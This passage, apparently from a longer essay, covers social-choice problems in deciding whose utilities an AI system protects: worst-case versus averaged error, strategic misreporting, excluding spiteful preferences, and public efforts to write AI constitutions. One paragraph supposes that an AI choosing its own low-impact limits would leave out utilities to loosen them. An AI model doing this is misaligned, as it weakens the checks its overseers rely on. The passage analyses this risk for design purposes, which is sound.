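How much people will argue over the list depends on how the authority combines the errors. We can see this with the two coarse models from earlier: $Q$, which is exact for the irrigator and the builder, and $Q'$, which is exact for the fisher. The table scales every utility from 0 to 1.

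| Score | $Q$ without the fisher | $Q$ with the fisher | $Q'$ without the fisher | $Q'$ with the fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Average error, fisher's weight 0.01 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.066 |

Under the worst-case rule, counting the fisher's utility as plausible changes the choice from $Q$ to $Q'$. If the authority approves only models whose largest error is at most 0.1, the fisher can block $Q$ no matter how many irrigators are happy with it. This is close to a veto, but the fisher can't block a model that is accurate about fish, and can't decide between two models if both have larger errors for somebody else than for the fisher.

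When the authority averages over the listed utilities, adding the fisher's utility with a weight of 0.01 changes almost nothing, because the choice switches to $Q'$ only if that weight is above 0.25. A small group's utility can therefore be on the list and still be outweighed every time.

The two rules also differ in whether it matters how many individuals share a utility. Baum worries that if AI systems had standing, somebody could copy them until they outvoted everyone else. Copying would have no effect under the worst-case rule, because a thousand identical utilities have the same largest error as one. For the same reason, excluding most members of a group has no effect under this rule if at least one remains. If weights follow headcount, each copy or exclusion shifts the average.

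### Exaggerating to get a better model

People who know how the authority will use their answers have a reason to distort them. Giving every utility the same range doesn't prevent this, because people can still misreport the shape of their utility.

Suppose the authority averages the reported errors with weights of 0.36 for the irrigator, 0.36 for the builder and 0.28 for the fisher. With honest reports, $Q$ scores 0.056 and $Q'$ scores 0.048, so the authority picks $Q'$. The irrigator, whose true utility is $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, 1)$, prefers $Q$ because its error under $Q$ is 0. If it instead reports $(0, 0, \tfrac12, 1)$, its reported error is still 0 under $Q$ but rises to 0.1 under $Q'$. This raises the score of $Q'$ to 0.060, so the authority switches to $Q$.

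This lie wouldn't work under the worst-case rule, because no reported utility with a range of 1 can produce an error above 0.1 under $Q'$, and the fisher's honest error under $Q$ is 0.2. But a single false claim can still change which model wins under that rule. Suppose only the irrigator and the builder are on the list, and the engineer who built $Q'$ claims to be a fisher. The score of $Q$ then rises from 0 to 0.2, and $Q'$ wins.

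*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists many other ways to bias such a process, including loaded survey questions, gerrymandering and keeping opponents from taking part. It also cites Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result that, under common conditions, no voting rule can remove the incentive to misreport. The result covers deterministic rules that use people's rankings to choose between three or more options, and that let every option win under some rankings. Any such rule either always picks the same person's top choice or sometimes lets someone get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

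If the distance protects every utility with a range of 1 instead of relying on the reports, nobody gains by lying, because no report can change the distance. This larger class gives a looser guarantee. But if people are likely to lie, the smaller class may have less of an advantage than it seems to, because one well-chosen false report can already raise a model's score to its value under the larger class.

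### Leaving the choice to data or to an AI

The elicitation methods described earlier infer utilities from people's choices, which removes some of the designer's discretion. But the designer still decides whose choices to record, and therefore whose preferences count. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so its designers had in effect given more say to people who typed more. A vocal minority soon taught it to write obscenities, which many other people didn't want.

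For their low-impact penalty, Armstrong and Levinstein would let an AI select a class of utility functions that probably contains actual or potential human ones, or something close enough. The designers would then add a variety of other utilities in case the AI's selection has weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

In a third sense of "likely", the AI would estimate how likely it is that somebody holds a given utility. This is a question about psychology, not about which utility is right, and a very capable AI might be good at answering it from evidence. But the instruction to protect whatever humans might value already limits direct protection to human values. Animals are protected only if some human cares about them or the designers add their interests by hand.

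An AI that selects the limits on its own behaviour might also prefer loose ones. Removing utilities from the class never increases the penalty, so such an AI would have a reason to leave some out. Having a separate system choose the utilities would help, provided it didn't share the first AI's goals. The designers' additions also help, but only when they cover utilities the AI left out. The designers can add utilities generously, because each unnecessary one makes the AI somewhat less useful, while a missing one could allow serious damage.

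### Excluding spite and unreasonable doctrines

Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add up people's utilities, but *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) leaves out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Harsanyi argued that utilitarian concern for other people rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. The rule removes only those preferences, so a spiteful fisher's desire for fish would still count.

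In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls instead argues that citizens owe each other a justification for political power that all *reasonable* people could accept. He counts people as reasonable if they offer fair terms of cooperation and recognise that others can think carefully and still reach different conclusions. Someone whose doctrine requires suppressing all others keeps the ordinary rights of a citizen but can't demand that the justification suit that doctrine.

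Both rules need somebody to apply them. Baum notes that excluding antisocial people requires a definition of "antisocial", and that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time. Envy is also hard to distinguish from a legitimate complaint about inequality. If the fisher resents the builder's profits, the builder may call it malice even though the fisher considers it a matter of justice. People who fail Rawls's test can similarly reply that it assumes the liberal values they dispute. Supporters can answer that any terms of cooperation must exclude those who refuse to cooperate, but they would still have to define what counts as refusal.

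These exclusions matter less for a protected class than one might expect. Suppose a vandal wants the dam to fail, and the vandal's utility is the negative of the downstream village's. Removing either utility from the list leaves the distance unchanged as long as the other stays, as with the irrigator and the builder. If the village isn't on the list, removing the vandal could also remove the village's only protection. Similarly, someone who wants to keep water from a religious minority and a member of that minority who fears this both need a model that tracks who gets the water.

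Excluding a utility matters much more when the authority chooses a gate setting than when it checks its model. If it added the vandal's utility to the village's, the two would cancel out and the authority would be indifferent to a disaster. An authority can therefore include more utilities when it checks its model than when it chooses its actions.

### Asking the public

Several AI companies have asked members of the public how their systems should behave. These exercises collected principles and ratings instead of utility functions, but their organisers faced the same decisions about whose views to count, how to measure them and how to handle revisions.

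*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic. Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, and the researchers wanted the public to write the list. They recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that the training method couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

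They then sorted the participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, which produced two groups, and scored each statement $s$ by its *group-aware consensus*:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This score multiplies the shares of each group that agree. If 95% of one group and 20% of the other agree, the score is 0.19. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. No factor can exceed 1, so a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of *each* group agreed with it.

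*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is right about smaller minorities, although the cut-off requires more than a majority and either large group could block a statement. Suppose fishers make up 1% of all participants and belong to a group that contains half of the participants. If everyone except the fishers supports a statement, 98% of that group still agrees, and the statement passes easily.

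The veto also works in the opposite direction from the one in a worst-case distance. A large group could keep a statement out of the public's constitution, but no group could add one without the other's support. In a worst-case distance, including one person's utility in the protected class is enough to protect something that nobody else cares about. Minority interests did get into the constitution when others supported them. For example, it asks for responses that are accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not specifically mention.

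The researchers trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But its answers to opinion polls matched those of American political groups less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's emphasis on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from how they would, so they may not choose a model that imitates their opinions.

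The experiment shows that a public process can produce a usable list of principles with little or no loss of ability in the model. It doesn't show that the model followed the list, which the researchers had no direct way to measure. They also let the model decide what to do when principles conflict. A utility function has to specify these trade-offs, so the public chose the principles but not how much weight each one gets.

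OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. A language model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

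Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, also weighing risks that the participants hadn't considered, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. It also acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The public could therefore influence the list, but OpenAI kept the power to revise it.

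*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, comes closer to measuring utilities. Participants in the same study had rated criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could write their own. The researchers released a full set of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a core set with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes both a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to leave religious commentary out, while the core set includes neither.

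Hitzig and colleagues tested both sets on new responses, using rankings from 982 people. With either set, the higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons. The full set matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core set matched it on 76%. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the core set keeps most of the signal but often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives. These findings are consistent, because a test of agreement with typical raters can't detect much harm to a small group, just as a similar test would rate a reservoir model that ignored the fisher as almost perfect.

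The scoring rule for the full set weights each criterion in proportion to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so one person who gives their own criterion a 10 has as much influence as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5. This protects unusual views better than weighting by the number of raters would, but it also rewards exaggerated ratings.

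Anthropic has since gathered views on a much larger scale for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, in which an AI interviewer asked users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. All of them already used the company's product, so the study left out people who avoid AI. Many participants felt both hope and alarm, and sorting them into groups, each with a single set of values, would miss this kind of conflict.

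None of these exercises gave the public the final decision. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document to guide the company's models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls that document the final authority on the company's vision for the models, and credits many contributors inside and outside the company, as well as several of the models. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The proposal concerns how fast to develop AI, but a similar assembly could control a list of protected values.

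### Who decides who decides

Somebody would still have to design such an assembly, choose how to select its members and set its first agenda. People who disagree about values will often disagree about these choices too. The irrigator may want only landowners to vote, and the fisher may want everyone who uses the water to have a say. Each rule reflects a view about whose interests matter. Voting on the voting rule requires another voting rule, and so on. The AI researcher Prasad calls a version of this the *democratic imposition problem*, in which designers have to impose some values to set up a process whose legitimacy depends on not imposing values.

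Baum answers that designers should admit that they are making ethical decisions and defend them directly. They might even choose an ethical theory themselves instead of aggregating other people's values. This approach is honest, and it ends the regress by argument. But people who reject the argument still have to live with the result, and those who favor a procedural justification object to that.

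Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes up Baum's point that social choice seems unable to settle questions of standing, measurement and aggregation. It turns instead to principles that people reach through voting, discussion and civic engagement. As Huang and colleagues quote it, the aim is to find principles that "are widely held to be fair" rather than the true moral theory. People would still have to agree on what makes a process fair, but this regress is a practical problem only if they disagree about procedures as much as about the dam. The irrigator and the fisher might both accept a lottery for seats on a panel, even though neither would accept the other's gate setting.

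Another answer is to start with whatever institution exists and let it correct itself. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which began when men voted for it. This can work, but people who already have a vote may lose by sharing it, so they are most willing to admit newcomers who would have little influence. In the reservoir example, admitting the fisher under the worst-case rule raises the error for the irrigator and the builder from 0 to 0.067, which gives them a reason to refuse. If the fisher would get a weight of only 0.01 in an average, the authority keeps $Q$, and the irrigator and the builder lose nothing by agreeing.

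One could take that decision away from them and admit anyone who can show that they are affected by the dam, much as a court requires a person to have enough connection to a case. But who is affected depends on what the authority might do. A village downstream has no stake in a choice between two ways of storing water, but it has a large one if the authority is also considering a sudden release. So somebody has to decide which options are open before anyone can decide whom to admit.

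An authority can also find out how much the dispute matters by scoring its models under every seriously proposed list. If the same model wins each time, the authority can use it while the argument continues. Here the dispute matters under the worst-case rule, because adding the fisher to the list changes the winner from $Q$ to $Q'$. The authority then has a reason to ask for a third model that is accurate for all three people, since building one may be easier than getting them to agree on who belongs on the list.
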